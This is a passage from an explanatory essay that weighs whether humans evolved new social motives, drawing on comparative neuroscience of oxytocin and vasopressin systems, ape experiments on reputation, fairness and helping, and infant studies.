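| AgRP neurons | A highly active gene for an angiotensin receptor | No sign of it |
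| Three clusters from the preoptic area and lateral hypothalamus | High activity of the gene for MC4R, a receptor involved in appetite | Matching cells without it |

Tadross and colleagues study obesity, so their examples are mostly about appetite, but one may matter more for social behaviour. In a cluster of neurons that probably make vasopressin, the oxytocin gene was active together with two other genes. In mice, these three genes mark different cells.

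These results show that evolution can keep a type of neuron and change what it responds to, as the changed-settings hypothesis requires. They don't show that this happened to a human social drive. The eleven donors were too few, and too unevenly split by sex, to compare men and women well. RNA data are also better evidence that a cell uses a gene than that it doesn't.

### Differences from mice are not yet differences from apes

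Tadross and colleagues compared humans only with mice, so the 30 unmatched clusters in the well-sampled region may not be unique to humans. Their paper nevertheless describes these clusters as human-specific, and a later review, *From identity to function*, does the same. A cluster that mice lack may be present in chimpanzees, in all apes or in every primate, or mice may have lost it. The human and mouse lineages separated about 90 million years ago, and humans and chimpanzees shared the same ancestors for more than nine-tenths of the time since then.

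As a rough estimate, if the 30 clusters had appeared at a steady rate in the human lineage over 90 million years, about two would have appeared in the six or seven million years since the split from chimpanzees. Evolution is rarely that steady, so the real number could easily be zero or ten. To find out, researchers would need to sample chimpanzees and macaques in the same way and match their cells with the human ones.

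Preuss (2006) argues in *Who's afraid of Homo sapiens?* that neuroscientists mostly study rats, mice and macaques, and assume that the findings apply widely. Even when humans differ from one of these animals, researchers can't conclude that the feature is uniquely human until they have looked for it in apes.

Researchers once suggested that large, spindle-shaped cells called von Economo neurons might be unique to humans, but Lancaster recounts that others later found them in other mammals. Rosehip neurons, a type of cortical cell, could also turn out not to be unique to humans, since researchers had so far compared them only with mouse cells.

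Vasopressin is a similar case. Many rodents have a prominent group of vasopressin-producing cells in the medial amygdala, which sends dense fibres to other parts of the forebrain. Rogers (2019), in *Evolution of the Oxytocin and Vasopressin Systems in Humans and Great Apes*, concluded from stained brain tissue that humans, chimpanzees, bonobos and rhesus macaques all differ from those rodents in this respect. The difference is therefore probably much older than humans, though someone who compared only humans with mice might have mistaken it for a change in human social drives.

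Researchers have compared individual cells from humans and other primates, but the main results concern the cortex. In the studies that Lancaster reviews, the activity of some genes differed between the cortical cells of humans and other primates, especially in the brain's immune cells. But every type of human cortical neuron also existed in at least one other primate, and great apes had the same proportions of cell types in each cortical layer. Sousa and colleagues knew of no cell type unique to the human brain, though they noted that most of the search had been in the neocortex, the six-layered sheet that makes up most of the cortex.

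This is useful evidence against a new human motive built into the cortex, which some evolutionary psychologists might propose. It is little evidence for or against new reward circuits in the hypothalamus or brainstem.

### Oxytocin and vasopressin in apes

Researchers do have data from apes on oxytocin and vasopressin, whose receptors differ clearly between vole species. Rogers mapped these receptors in the brains of seven chimpanzees, six of them female, that had died naturally. She soaked thin brain slices in a solution of radioactive molecules that stick to the receptors, then laid the slices on film, which darkened wherever the molecules had stuck.

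*Distribution of brain oxytocin and vasopressin V1a receptors in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* (2022) reports oxytocin receptors in the hypothalamus, the substantia nigra (a midbrain area that makes dopamine), the medial amygdala and the lateral septum. Vasopressin receptors were more widespread and also appeared in the cortex and throughout the amygdala. The most striking difference from humans was that the chimpanzees had no oxytocin receptors that the method could detect in the nucleus accumbens and the ventral pallidum, two forebrain areas involved in reward where humans do have them.

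This looks like a changed setting, in apes rather than mice. But the evidence is better for the ventral pallidum than for the nucleus accumbens. Researchers have found oxytocin receptors in the human ventral pallidum with methods similar to Rogers's, whereas her thesis relies on RNA measurements for the human accumbens. A cell can make RNA for a receptor in one place and use the receptor at the far end of a fibre, so RNA and receptor measurements may give different locations.

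The difference may also have more to do with romantic partners than with reputation or strangers. Marmosets and titi monkeys, which form lasting pairs, have oxytocin or vasopressin receptors in the accumbens, while macaques and chimpanzees, which don't, appear to have neither there. If pair-bonding is the reason, the human pattern isn't unique, and several primate lines may have evolved something like it. Rogers suggests testing this by looking for oxytocin receptors in the ventral pallidum of gibbons, the apes best known for forming pairs.

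A broader contrast in the 2022 paper is less convincing. In chimpanzees and most other monkeys and apes studied, oxytocin receptors are in fewer places than vasopressin receptors, but human studies report the opposite. One of the main human studies, from 1991, did not map the cortex, where chimpanzees have many vasopressin receptors. Part of the difference could therefore come from which brain regions the researchers examined.

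Data on human oxytocin and vasopressin receptors are sparse. The review *Oxytocin and vasopressin* (2015) describes disputes over method and the lack of a tracer for imaging either receptor in a living person's brain. *Oxytocin and the Neurobiology of Prosocial Behavior* reproduces a map of oxytocin-receptor RNA, averaged from six people, that shows above-average levels in several areas beneath the cortex. Receptor levels also differ between individuals. Rogers cites *Effect of age and autism spectrum disorder on oxytocin receptor density* (Freeman, Palumbo and colleagues, 2018) as evidence that autistic people have fewer oxytocin receptors in the ventral pallidum. With so few brains studied from either species, differences between species are hard to separate from differences between individuals.

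The findings are least informative about the regions that matter most to Byrnes's explanation. Rogers reports that receptor positions in the hypothalamus vary between primate species with no clear relation to behaviour, and her samples did not include most of the chimpanzee brainstem. Humans, macaques, marmosets and titi monkeys all have oxytocin receptors in the superior colliculus, which may help newborns find faces. Humans also have vasopressin receptors in a brainstem nucleus that helps keep the gaze steady. Byrnes's explanation of the desire for approval depends on strong reactions to eye contact, so a difference between humans and chimpanzees in either the superior colliculus or this nucleus would be especially interesting.

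Rogers also stained the cells that make the two hormones, and the fibres that carry them, in three humans, seven chimpanzees, seven bonobos and five macaques. All four species had the cells in the same main nuclei of the hypothalamus. However, macaques and chimpanzees had denser vasopressin fibres in the lateral septum and parts of the amygdala than bonobos and humans did. She suggests this may help explain why chimpanzees are more aggressive and territorial than bonobos.

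If those densities are typical, they changed at least twice. Either humans and bonobos lost fibres separately, or the common ancestor of all three apes lost them and chimpanzees regained them. Since chimpanzees and bonobos separated only one or two million years ago, at least one of the changes was recent. This supports the idea that such settings can shift quickly in apes as well as in rodents. But bonobos share the human pattern, so the pattern can't by itself explain a motive that only humans have.

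Chimpanzees also differ from one another near the vasopressin receptor gene, where some lack a stretch of 360 DNA letters that humans and bonobos have. Studies that Rogers cites have linked this deletion with lower sociability, particularly in males, and with poorer performance on tasks that require following someone else's attention. Links between a single gene and behaviour often fail to replicate in larger samples, but a deletion like this could alter how much receptor a cell makes without changing the receptor itself.

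### Connections between the cortex and the older regions

Comparing only the size of the cortex and the cells of the hypothalamus would leave out the fibres between them. Preuss recalls a 1970 lecture in which the neuroscientist Karl Pribram suggested that the distinctive feature of the human brain was how the cortex connects to movement-related structures beneath it. Pribram was thinking of language and meaning, but human motives could also depend on distinctive connections between the cortex and the structures beneath it.

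In Byrnes's theory, learned ideas affect innate drives only if signals from the Learning Subsystem reach the hypothalamus or brainstem. Suppose a chimpanzee has the same reward circuit as a human and can work out that an absent companion is pleased with it. If too few fibres carry this information to the circuit, the chimpanzee will get no reward from the thought. If humans have more of these fibres, the same circuit could produce what looks like a new motive.

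A larger cortex might send some extra fibres to the hypothalamus simply because it has more neurons. The neurons that send fibres out of the cortex are mostly in its deeper layers, and Lancaster reports that the human cortex is layered much like that of other apes. If one cortical neuron in 10,000 sent a fibre to the hypothalamus (an invented figure), a chimpanzee with 8 billion cortical neurons would have 800,000 such fibres and a human with 16 billion would have 1.6 million. The human hypothalamus would then receive twice as many signals without any mutation that specifically affected social drives.

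Alternatively, evolution could have increased the share of cortical neurons that connect to the hypothalamus, much as a larger share of motor neurons reaches the call-producing midbrain in singing mice. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by measuring shares as well as totals. If the share is the same in humans and chimpanzees, the extra fibres fit the same-drives hypothesis. If the human share is larger, evolution has changed something besides the size of the cortex, which would be closer to a changed setting. Only a connection that apes lack would fit the new-circuit hypothesis.

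Fibres also run from the hypothalamus to the cortex. Rogers found oxytocin and vasopressin fibres in the cortex of humans and chimpanzees, and she thinks they come from the hypothalamus. They were more extensive in both species than in macaques. Most were in the same areas in humans and chimpanzees, but vasopressin fibres in one part of the insula, an area involved in empathy and in sensing the state of the body, appeared only in humans. These fibres are one of the few candidates for a connection with the hypothalamus that is new in humans. However, all the human tissue came from men, and the fibres were sparse enough in many places that a small sample could miss them.

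Researchers can't map these connections as thoroughly in people as in mice, because the best methods require injecting a living brain and later removing it. Diffusion imaging avoids this by measuring how water moves along nerve fibres, and it works well for large bundles. August describes how it revealed that a language pathway has a prominent branch into the temporal lobe in humans but not in chimpanzees or macaques. Sparse fibres that end in a hypothalamic nucleus a few millimetres across are much harder to see.

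### What present methods could miss

A change in the strength of existing synapses would be among the hardest to detect. Suppose that eye contact activates the same arousal neurons in humans and chimpanzees, through the same number of synapses, but that each synapse is stronger in humans, so that arousal is 0.6 instead of 0.3. With feeling at 0.6 and liking at 0.8, Byrnes's formula gives a human a reward of 0.288 for a smile, twice the chimpanzee's 0.144. Yet any difference in RNA could be too small to detect in samples from a few donors.

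Receptor maps can also miss receptors. Rogers notes that oxytocin receptors at the tips of nerve fibres may not show up on film, and that a very low density might be enough to affect behaviour. Oxytocin may therefore still have an effect in areas that look blank on a map.

Adult brains also provide little evidence about the timing of development, and the youngest chimpanzee in Rogers's study was 21 years old. Human infants might briefly have many more receptors for some social signal, or a circuit might mature earlier in humans. Either difference could affect everything learned afterwards, even if the adult brains of the two species looked alike. Experience can also alter the oxytocin and vasopressin systems, creating differences between adults that are not inherited.

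Researchers need living tissue to measure synaptic strength directly. They can study living cortex that surgeons sometimes remove from patients, for example to treat epilepsy, but surgeons have no reason to remove a healthy hypothalamus. Researchers can also compare living human and chimpanzee cells without harming anyone by growing organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue, from stem cells. But organoids can't see or interact with others, so researchers could not use them to measure how strongly a person's arousal neurons respond to a friend's gaze.

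## What apes do and do not care about

Researchers can test whether a chimpanzee behaves better when somebody is watching, although nobody can yet measure how strongly a friend's gaze affects its arousal neurons. Chimpanzees and bonobos are the closest living relatives of humans, so a motive that we share with both is probably older than the human line. A motive that they lack is harder to interpret, because apes differ from humans in what they understand, in how they grow up and possibly in their drives, and any of these differences could be the reason. The most useful experiments are therefore those in which the apes clearly understand the situation and still don't care.

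### Being watched

In *Five-Year Olds, but Not Chimpanzees, Attempt to Manage Their Reputations*, Engelmann, Herrmann and Tomasello (2012) gave children and chimpanzees chances to help or steal, with and without an observer. The 96 children played a game in which they had to fill a sheet with five stickers. In the stealing task, a child got only four stickers and could finish the sheet only by taking one meant for another child. In the helping task, the child had a spare sticker and could keep it or leave it for the next player. The observer was a slightly older child from another group at the same day-care centre, who had no authority to punish anyone.

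Fourteen chimpanzees could pull a rope that moved food either towards a low-ranking female or out of her reach. Their observer was a high-ranking male.

| | Watched | Not watched |
|---|---|---|
| Children who stole | 4% | 24% |
| Children who helped | 28% | 11% |
| Chimpanzees that stole | 20% | 23% |
| Chimpanzees that helped | 34% | 36% |

The figures are percentages of trials. The effect on the children's stealing was statistically reliable, but the effect on their helping was only a trend. Each chimpanzee had four trials in each condition, or 56 trials per figure, so the difference with an observer present was one helpful act and two thefts. An effect as large as the children's would probably have shown up in a sample of this size, but a small one could easily have been missed.

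The children had more reason to steal than the chimpanzees did. A child gained a sticker by stealing and lost one by helping, whereas a chimpanzee gained and lost nothing, because it could not eat the food it took away. Engelmann and colleagues chose this design because they expected chimpanzees to steal almost every time if they could eat the food. But an ape with nothing to gain from theft also has little to hide. It is also unclear what a high-ranking male would approve of. If he doesn't care whether a low-ranking female eats, even an ape that wanted his approval would have no reason to feed her. The researchers thought chimpanzees might steal more in front of him to look dominant, but the chimpanzees didn't do that either.

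Engelmann and colleagues offer two explanations. Chimpanzees may be unable to think about what others think of them, or they may know that others are judging them and not care. The researchers suspect that both are partly true. *No good deed goes unpunished*, a review of how people react to generosity, gives further support for the first explanation. Managing a reputation requires guessing what motives others will see behind one's actions, and this is harder than recognising a simple intention, which apes can probably do.

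Apes judge one another as partners. In an earlier experiment, chimpanzees preferred partners they knew to be good at working together. They can also compete to be chosen. In *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game* (Sánchez-Amaro, Maurits and Haun, 2024), two chimpanzees could offer food to a third, which could accept only one of the offers. The competitors raised their offers as the trials went on. This looks more like competition for food than concern for reputation, since the winner gets food at once. Even a clear audience effect in apes would need careful interpretation, because cleaner wrasse, which are small reef fish, also cooperate more in front of an audience, and few people would say they want to be admired.

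### Refusing a bad offer

In the ultimatum game, people turn down an offer of two dollars out of ten, even though refusing leaves both players with nothing. People typically offer 40% to 50% and routinely refuse offers below 20%, although this varies between societies.

Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007), in *Chimpanzees Are Rational Maximizers in an Ultimatum Game*, tested eleven chimpanzees in a version of the game. The proposer chose between two trays of raisins by pulling one halfway towards the cages. The responder could accept by pulling the tray the rest of the way, or refuse by doing nothing for a minute. One tray always held eight raisins for the proposer and two for the responder. Depending on the trial, the other tray offered an equal split, two for the proposer and eight for the responder, the same eight and two, or all ten for the proposer.

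When chimpanzees could propose an equal split of ten raisins, they chose to keep eight and offer two in 39 of 52 trials, and responders refused only two of those 39 offers. People refuse an offer of two most often when the proposer could have split equally. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, α measures how much someone dislikes having less than another. Anyone whose α is above one-third should refuse two out of ten, so either these chimpanzees had a lower α or the game did not bring out their dislike of having less.

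The responders also stayed calm, with tantrums or threatening displays in less than 2% of trials. In an earlier experiment, the same animals reacted this way 40% of the time when they lost food they already had. So chimpanzees have the anger that Byrnes thinks might explain human refusals, but a stingy offer doesn't seem to provoke it. Their anger might have different innate triggers, or they might not see the offer as something the proposer has done to them.

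The game may not have been a fair test. Responders accepted 14 of the 25 offers that gave them nothing, which is hard to explain by self-interest. Control trials suggested that they sometimes found it hard not to pull a rod within reach. Proctor, Williamson and colleagues (2013), in *Chimpanzees Play the Ultimatum Game*, cite an experiment in which people also accepted most offers when they played face to face, over repeated trials, and had to wait a minute to refuse.

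Proctor's team replaced the trays with tokens. The equal token was worth three slices of banana to each chimpanzee, and the other was worth five to the proposer and one to the partner. The proposer handed a token to its partner, which could accept by returning it to the experimenter. The four proposers chose the equal token in 0% to 17% of trials in a preliminary test with a passive partner, and in 58% to 92% when they needed the partner's cooperation.

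Proctor and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that chimpanzees and humans have similar preferences about dividing rewards. Only two of the four proposers chose the equal token more often than chance, so the other two might have been choosing at random because the extra step confused them. No responder ever refused an offer, equal or unequal, so there is no sign that responders disliked getting less. One responder did spit water at the proposer three times and hit the mesh between them twice. If such threats made the proposer more generous, she was being fair to avoid trouble.

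In *Chimpanzees and bonobos use social leverage in an ultimatum game*, a later experiment, Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano (2021) made refusing easy by sometimes giving the responder a reward it could take instead of the offer. For example, the proposer might choose between keeping five pieces of food while offering one and keeping three while offering three, when the responder could take two pieces elsewhere. If the responder took those two, the proposer got nothing.

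The six chimpanzees and three bonobos made better offers when the responder had this alternative. Responders took it more often after a selfish offer, but they didn't need a sense of fairness to prefer two pieces to one. Without an alternative, they accepted almost every offer. Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano think the proposers probably learned from earlier refusals rather than foreseeing them. Either way, the proposers adjusted to what a partner could do to them. They also chose the selfish option a little less often when the partner had no alternative than when nobody was there. This might reflect some goodwill, but that partner could still refuse by doing nothing.

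### Unequal pay

The best-known evidence for fairness in animals comes from capuchin monkeys. In 2003 Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal had pairs of capuchins trade small rocks for food. A monkey normally handed over its rock for a piece of cucumber, but when its partner got grapes, it often kept the rock or rejected the cucumber, and sometimes threw it out of the cage. The effect appeared in the five females tested to the end but not in the males.

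A monkey that sees grapes may be disappointed to get cucumber whether or not another monkey gets the grapes. To test this, Brosnan and de Waal also put grapes in an empty cage. The monkeys refused more cucumber then too, but their refusals became rarer as the session went on. When a partner was eating the grapes, refusals became more frequent. This difference is only weak evidence that the partner mattered, because the study had five animals.

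Two decades of similar experiments followed, with conflicting results. Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, collected the raw data from 23 of them, covering 302 animals of 18 species and 60,430 observations. Showing an animal a better food than the one it received multiplied the odds of a refusal by about 1.7. Among conditions in which the better food was visible, whether a partner received it made no difference on average (odds ratio 1.0, 95% confidence interval about 0.7 to 1.4). Results for chimpanzees and capuchins alone were also null, though less precise. People in equivalent experiments do respond to the comparison with a partner, beyond their disappointment at not getting the better reward.

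Chimpanzees may be disappointed in the experimenter as well as in the food. In *Social disappointment explains chimpanzees' behaviour in the inequity aversion task*, Engelmann, Clift and colleagues (2017) had either a person or a machine hand out the less attractive food, with or without a partner present. Chimpanzees refused the food more often when it came from a person, but no more often when a partner was present. In a statement from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology (2017), Engelmann suggested that chimpanzees compare how someone treats them with how that individual could have treated them. Such an expectation is fairly sophisticated socially, and it concerns only the chimpanzee's own treatment.

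Bonobos may be different. In *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*, Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025) repeated an older token experiment and pooled the old and new results, for a total of nine bonobos. The odds that a bonobo would trade its token were 3.25 times as high when its partner got the same food as when the partner got something better. The team then tested six bonobos with food handed out by a person or a machine. The bonobos refused most often when the machine gave a partner better food, and disappointment in a human cannot explain that. But they showed no such reaction when a person did the same, although a person had handed out the food in the first experiment. Radovanović and colleagues have no good explanation for this, and only three bonobos received food from the machine.

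If the result holds up, it will matter for all three hypotheses. It would mean that at least one other ape dislikes having less than others, so humans would not have needed a new drive for that half of fairness. Bonobos and chimpanzees seem similar in general intelligence, so a difference between them would also suggest that this dislike can become stronger or weaker without much change in the world model.

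Fairness also includes a dislike of having more than others, and the apes show nothing comparable. In Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello's *Young children, but not chimpanzees, are averse to disadvantageous and advantageous inequities* (2016), children objected to unequal divisions whether they got less or more, but only when another child was involved. The nine chimpanzees tried only to get as much as they could, whether or not the situation was social. Chimpanzees don't appear to be spiteful either. In *Task Design Influences Prosociality in Captive Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, chimpanzees discarded food that they couldn't reach themselves, but did so no more often when another animal was eating it.

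### Feeding and helping others

Joan Silk and colleagues (2005) tested chimpanzees' concern for others by letting them choose between an option that fed only the chooser and one that also fed a neighbour. The chooser got the same food either way, so helping required no sacrifice. The chimpanzees chose the option that fed both no more often when a neighbour was present than when the other side was empty.

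Victoria Horner and colleagues (2011) got the opposite result using coloured tokens instead of a mechanical apparatus. Their chimpanzees preferred the token that fed both the chooser and its neighbour. Mendonça, Dahl and colleagues (2018) also report some generosity with a third method in *Touch-screen-guided task reveals a prosocial choice tendency by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*. The chimpanzees in the earlier experiment may have found the apparatus hard to understand, or been too absorbed in their own food to notice their neighbour's. *Task Design Influences Prosociality* describes the experiments as hard to reconcile because their methods and rewards differ so much.

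According to Proctor and colleagues, chimpanzees in Horner's experiment became more generous when the partner drew attention to itself. Similarly, rats fed a partner only if it could show that it was trying to reach the food. Byrnes's proposed circuit would produce this pattern because it responds to visible feelings, and more strongly when arousal is high. A simple dislike of being pestered would also produce it, and neither explanation requires anything unique to humans.

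Chimpanzees' restraint also seems to depend on who the other animal is. *Chimpanzees Stole Pineapple 61% of the Time From Friends, 70% From Strangers* (2026) describes an experiment at the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda, in which a chimpanzee could pull a rope to take a tray of fruit away from whoever was eating from it. When nobody was on the other side, every chimpanzee pulled the rope every time. So they held back somewhat when another animal was there, and slightly more when it was a friend. This might be a weak form of sympathy that extends mainly to friends, as the changed-settings hypothesis predicts for apes. But a chimpanzee also has more to lose by annoying a friend, and the difference between friends and strangers was small, at nine percentage points.

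Apes differ most clearly from children in how they share food or toys that two partners obtained together. Katharina Hamann and colleagues (2011) had pairs of three-year-olds pull ropes to bring in toys, and one child ended up with more than the other. The luckier child often evened out the split, and did so more after the two had worked together than when the toys were a windfall or each child had worked alone. Chimpanzees did not share more after working together. Wild chimpanzees do cooperate, since they hunt in groups and sometimes share meat, but they seem to lack the idea, or the feeling, that a partner has earned a share.

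### New motives, or a different upbringing?

Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who took part in many of these experiments, thinks that humans evolved new motives for cooperation. In his account, early humans came to depend on finding food together, so each needed partners and could choose among them. People who hogged the food ended up without partners. Natural selection therefore favoured people who wanted to share goals with others, cared how their partners were doing and worried about what those partners thought of them. As groups grew larger, these concerns extended to the group and its norms. Tomasello also thinks that humans evolved new ways of understanding other minds, so his account includes changes in both motives and the world model. He doesn't specify the reward circuits involved, and his account could be true under either the changed-settings or the new-circuit hypothesis.

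A comparison of two closely related macaque species supports one assumption he needs, that social motives can change while social understanding stays much the same. In *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind* (2025), the tolerant and despotic species did about equally well on several tests of social understanding, but they differed in boldness and in how their members treated one another. The monkeys had grown up in different societies, however, so some of the difference in temperament could be learned.

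Defenders of the same-drives hypothesis can reply that the tests favour children. An adult of the child's own species explains the game in words, while an ape sits behind mesh and has to work out the rules from experience. The children played for stickers and the apes for food, which is much harder to ignore. An ape's reaction may also reflect its trust in the experimenter more than its feelings towards its partner, as Engelmann's comparison of people and machines suggests. These are good reasons to distrust any single negative result, but they explain less convincingly why chimpanzees fail to share after working together, since no human needs to take part in that decision.

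A more ambitious reply, which Moore (2025) discusses in *Information-seeking in humans and great apes*, is Kliesch's hypothesis that human babies become so interested in other people during their first year because they can't move around by themselves. A curious young chimpanzee can go and explore, but a human baby's mind develops early while its body develops slowly, so it must learn about the world largely by watching its caregivers and how they respond to things. On this account, those habits of attention last into later life.

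If Kliesch is right, a small inherited change in how fast babies learn to move could have had large effects on social life without any change in reward circuits. This would preserve the same-drives hypothesis, because the genetic change would affect the baby's body and experience, and the old drives would then produce different social behavior. Kliesch's account explains why humans pay attention to one another better than it explains why they care about one another. A baby who watches her mother all day will learn a lot about her, but she needs some reason to care what her mother feels.

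### Apes that grow up with people

Apes that live closely with people from infancy provide a natural experiment for testing the same-drives hypothesis. They have ape genes and presumably ape drives, but they grow up around language, toys and attentive adults. If the hypothesis is right, their motives should become more human as their understanding does.

Growing up among humans does change what apes understand. Kanzi, a bonobo raised among researchers, learned to communicate by pointing at symbols and could follow many spoken requests he had never heard before. *A bonobo's make-believe tea party* (Wales, 2026) describes how his responses to a pretend tea party led scientists to reconsider whether other animals can imagine things. Other human-reared apes have become better at imitating people and pointing to things they want.

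Some apes are also helpful. Felix Warneken and Tomasello (2006) found that three young chimpanzees raised by people would hand their caretaker an object she was reaching for, without any reward. They helped much less when her goal was harder to see, while 18-month-old children helped in a wider range of situations. Warneken and other colleagues later found similar helping among chimpanzees at a sanctuary, so living in a human household isn't necessary. The apes may already have had the motive and needed only a problem they could understand. These findings are the best evidence from apes for the same-drives hypothesis.

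How these apes use their ability to communicate changes much less. Kanzi and other apes with language training mostly requested food, objects or games. Human toddlers also ask for things, but they point out dogs and aeroplanes too, apparently just so that somebody will look with them. If an ape found a caretaker's smile as rewarding as a child does, it should learn to point out interesting things to get smiles. It could learn this from the reward alone, without advanced reasoning about reputation. Apes rarely make such gestures, which suggests that they differ from children in what they find rewarding, or at least in how rewarding they find it.

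Apes raised in human homes still provide only weak evidence. Trainers often rewarded requests with the thing requested, which taught the apes to use communication to get things. Only a handful of apes have been raised this way, and many lost their mothers early or had other unusual experiences that could have altered their social development. A human home also gives an ape's world model richer experience to learn from, but the ape still has an ape's cortex. Two of the six bonobos in the unequal-pay experiment were hand-reared, but comparing them with the other four would provide little evidence.

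### Understanding without caring

A few of these experiments come close to showing that apes can understand a situation and still not care. Jensen and colleagues checked whether their chimpanzees could tell what the partner would get. They tested each animal alone, with the door to the partner's cage open so it could walk through and eat whatever was in the partner's dish. The chimpanzees chose the tray with more food in that dish more often than chance. When another chimpanzee would eat the food, the same information hardly affected their choices. The apes in the experiment with alternative rewards also took account of a partner's options when those options could leave them with less food.

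These results make it unlikely that apes are selfish just because they overlook what others get. They fit the view that humans have a stronger or additional reward for other people's welfare. But Byrnes's circuit responds to what another individual seems to feel, and a chimpanzee can know that two raisins will land in a dish without imagining how it feels to get two when five were possible. Ritov and colleagues point out that resenting an unfair offer is also mentally demanding, because the animal has to track both shares, compare them and realise that they could have been equal. Since chimpanzees seem able to compare alternative possibilities, Ritov's team thinks that motivation may be the more important limit in some species.

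A better test would first establish that an ape recognises a partner's disappointment, for example by checking whether it can use the partner's reaction to tell which box is empty. It would then test whether the ape gives up a little food to prevent that disappointment when the partner cannot retaliate or repay it. If the ape recognised the disappointment but did nothing to prevent it, that would be hard to reconcile with the same-drives hypothesis, unless the ape's upbringing had taught it to ignore others' feelings. A test of reputation would need an observer whose approval matters to the ape, watching behaviour that the observer is known to care about.

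Differences between individual apes could also help. If poor understanding is what holds apes back, those that read others best should also be the most generous and the most sensitive to an audience. If the two are unrelated, improving an ape's world model probably wouldn't be enough. Testing this takes far more animals than the six or fourteen in a typical experiment, so researchers have to combine results from many years. *EVApeCognition* (Sánchez-Amaro, Ebel van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset covering 18 years of research on great ape cognition. It could be a starting point, provided enough of the same apes have been tested both on reading others and on generosity or sensitivity to an audience.

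## When social motives appear in children, and how they vary between societies

It is often unclear whether an ape lacks a motive or doesn't understand the situation. Children eventually acquire both the understanding and the motive, so psychologists can study the order in which the two appear. If a motive appears before a baby could have learned it, it is probably innate. If it appears only after children learn certain ideas, and takes different forms in different societies, it is more likely to be learned.

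Neither inference is safe. An innate drive can mature late, or have no effect until the child acquires the ideas it responds to. A newborn might already have a drive for approval, for example, but it couldn't make her care about her reputation until she could tell what people thought of her. Learning also starts very early. Fetuses learn sounds and flavours in the womb, and by her first birthday a baby has had a year of milk and comfort from people who smile at her. The same timing can therefore fit either explanation:

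| When the motive appears | With an innate drive | With learning from older rewards |
|---|---|---|
| In the first months | The drive works from birth | Constant care teaches the motive quickly |
| Later, at a similar age everywhere | The drive matures then, or needs an idea that all children have by then | Children everywhere get similar lessons by that age |
| Later, at different ages or only in some societies | A general drive, such as one for approval, attaches to local customs | Societies reward different behaviour |

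### Do babies prefer helpers?

Newborns look longer at faces than at scrambled faces, and longer at eyes that meet theirs than at eyes that look away. This fits the crude innate detectors in Byrnes's theory. *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* (Geraci, Surian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five-day-olds also distinguish between kinds of social behaviour. The babies watched two looping animations side by side. In both, a grey ball twice moved up a slope and slid back. A second ball then pushed it to the top in one animation and to the bottom in the other.

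On average, 18 newborns looked at the helping for 45.6 seconds and at the hindering for 30.1 seconds. In a control, another 18 saw the second ball push a ball that never moved by itself, and they had no reliable overall preference. The team repeated the first version with 18 new babies and got almost the same result, but Geraci lost access to newborns before they could repeat the control.

Five-day-olds have had almost no chance to learn about helping, but they may not have recognised what they saw as helping. The helped ball ends up going the way it had started to go, while the hindered ball is forced back. Geraci and colleagues acknowledge that the babies may simply have preferred movements that matched. The babies' looking also doesn't show that they wanted the helping to happen.

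The best-known evidence comes from older babies. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed six- and ten-month-olds a similar scene with a climber, a helper and a hinderer, then let them reach for either the helper or the hinderer. Most chose the helper. In *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012), Scarf and colleagues pointed out that the climber bounced after reaching the top, so the babies might have liked whichever character they associated with bouncing. Hamlin responded in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (2015) with experiments that tested bouncing against social cues, and concluded that the climber's gaze towards its goal explained why babies preferred the helper.

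Other researchers have struggled to reproduce infants' preference for helpers. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) had detailed advice from Hamlin, but in their study, *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, only 16 of 32 infants reached for the helper. Lucca and colleagues then organised dozens of laboratories to test hundreds of infants with the same procedure. They found no preference for the helper, and concluded in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* that the effect is weaker than earlier studies suggested, develops later or doesn't exist.

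Different scenes may reveal a preference for helpers more reliably than the hill experiment. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, showed babies puppets that either returned a lost ball or took it away. The babies looked more at a puppet that always returned the ball, but this preference became unreliable when one of the two puppets acted out of character in one of five scenes. They also cite a pooled analysis in which the preference for helpers remains when the failed replications are included. The large replication is still a good reason to doubt the original hill experiment, because it tested more than a few dozen babies in more than one laboratory.

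Even if babies really do prefer helpers, that would be weak evidence that they care about others. A selfish baby could also prefer someone who helps strangers, because she may be useful to have around. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* raises another possibility, that babies take helping as a sign of how one individual feels about another without judging the helper's character.

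### Pointing and helping

At about twelve months, babies point at things they don't want, such as a passing dog. Ulf Liszkowski and colleagues (2004) varied how an adult responded to the pointing. Babies pointed on more occasions when the adult looked back and forth between them and the object and reacted with interest. When the adult only looked at the object, or only spoke happily to the baby, babies tended to repeat the gesture at once but pointed on fewer occasions over the session.

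This is good evidence that shared interest is rewarding by the age of one. It is also a slight problem for Byrnes's circuit, which should respond most strongly to a happy person looking straight at the baby, because the babies wanted her to look at the object too. The timing alone doesn't show that the reward is innate, since the babies might have learned in their first year that adults who share their interest stay longer and do more for them.

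Toddlers begin to help soon after. In Warneken and Tomasello's 2006 study, 22 of 24 children aged 18 months helped an unfamiliar adult at least once, without reward or praise. Many opened a cabinet for him when his hands were full, and they rarely handed back things he had thrown down on purpose. They must have understood something about his goals, but by that age most children have also had plenty of smiles and thanks for helping at home.

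Toddlers seem to help others even when those others haven't helped them. *Why help others?*, a review of research on rodents and young children, describes an experiment in which children aged two and a half could pull a lever that rewarded only themselves or one that also rewarded another child. Most chose to reward both, and it made no difference whether the other child had done the same for them. The children gave up nothing, however, so the experiment can't show how much they cared.

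### Smaller shares and larger shares

Babies may expect equal division long before they insist on it. *Young Children's Development of Fairness Preference* describes an experiment in which 19-month-olds looked longer when one of two puppets got both items than when each got one. But preschoolers often say people should share equally and then keep more for themselves, so children can know the rule without wanting to follow it.

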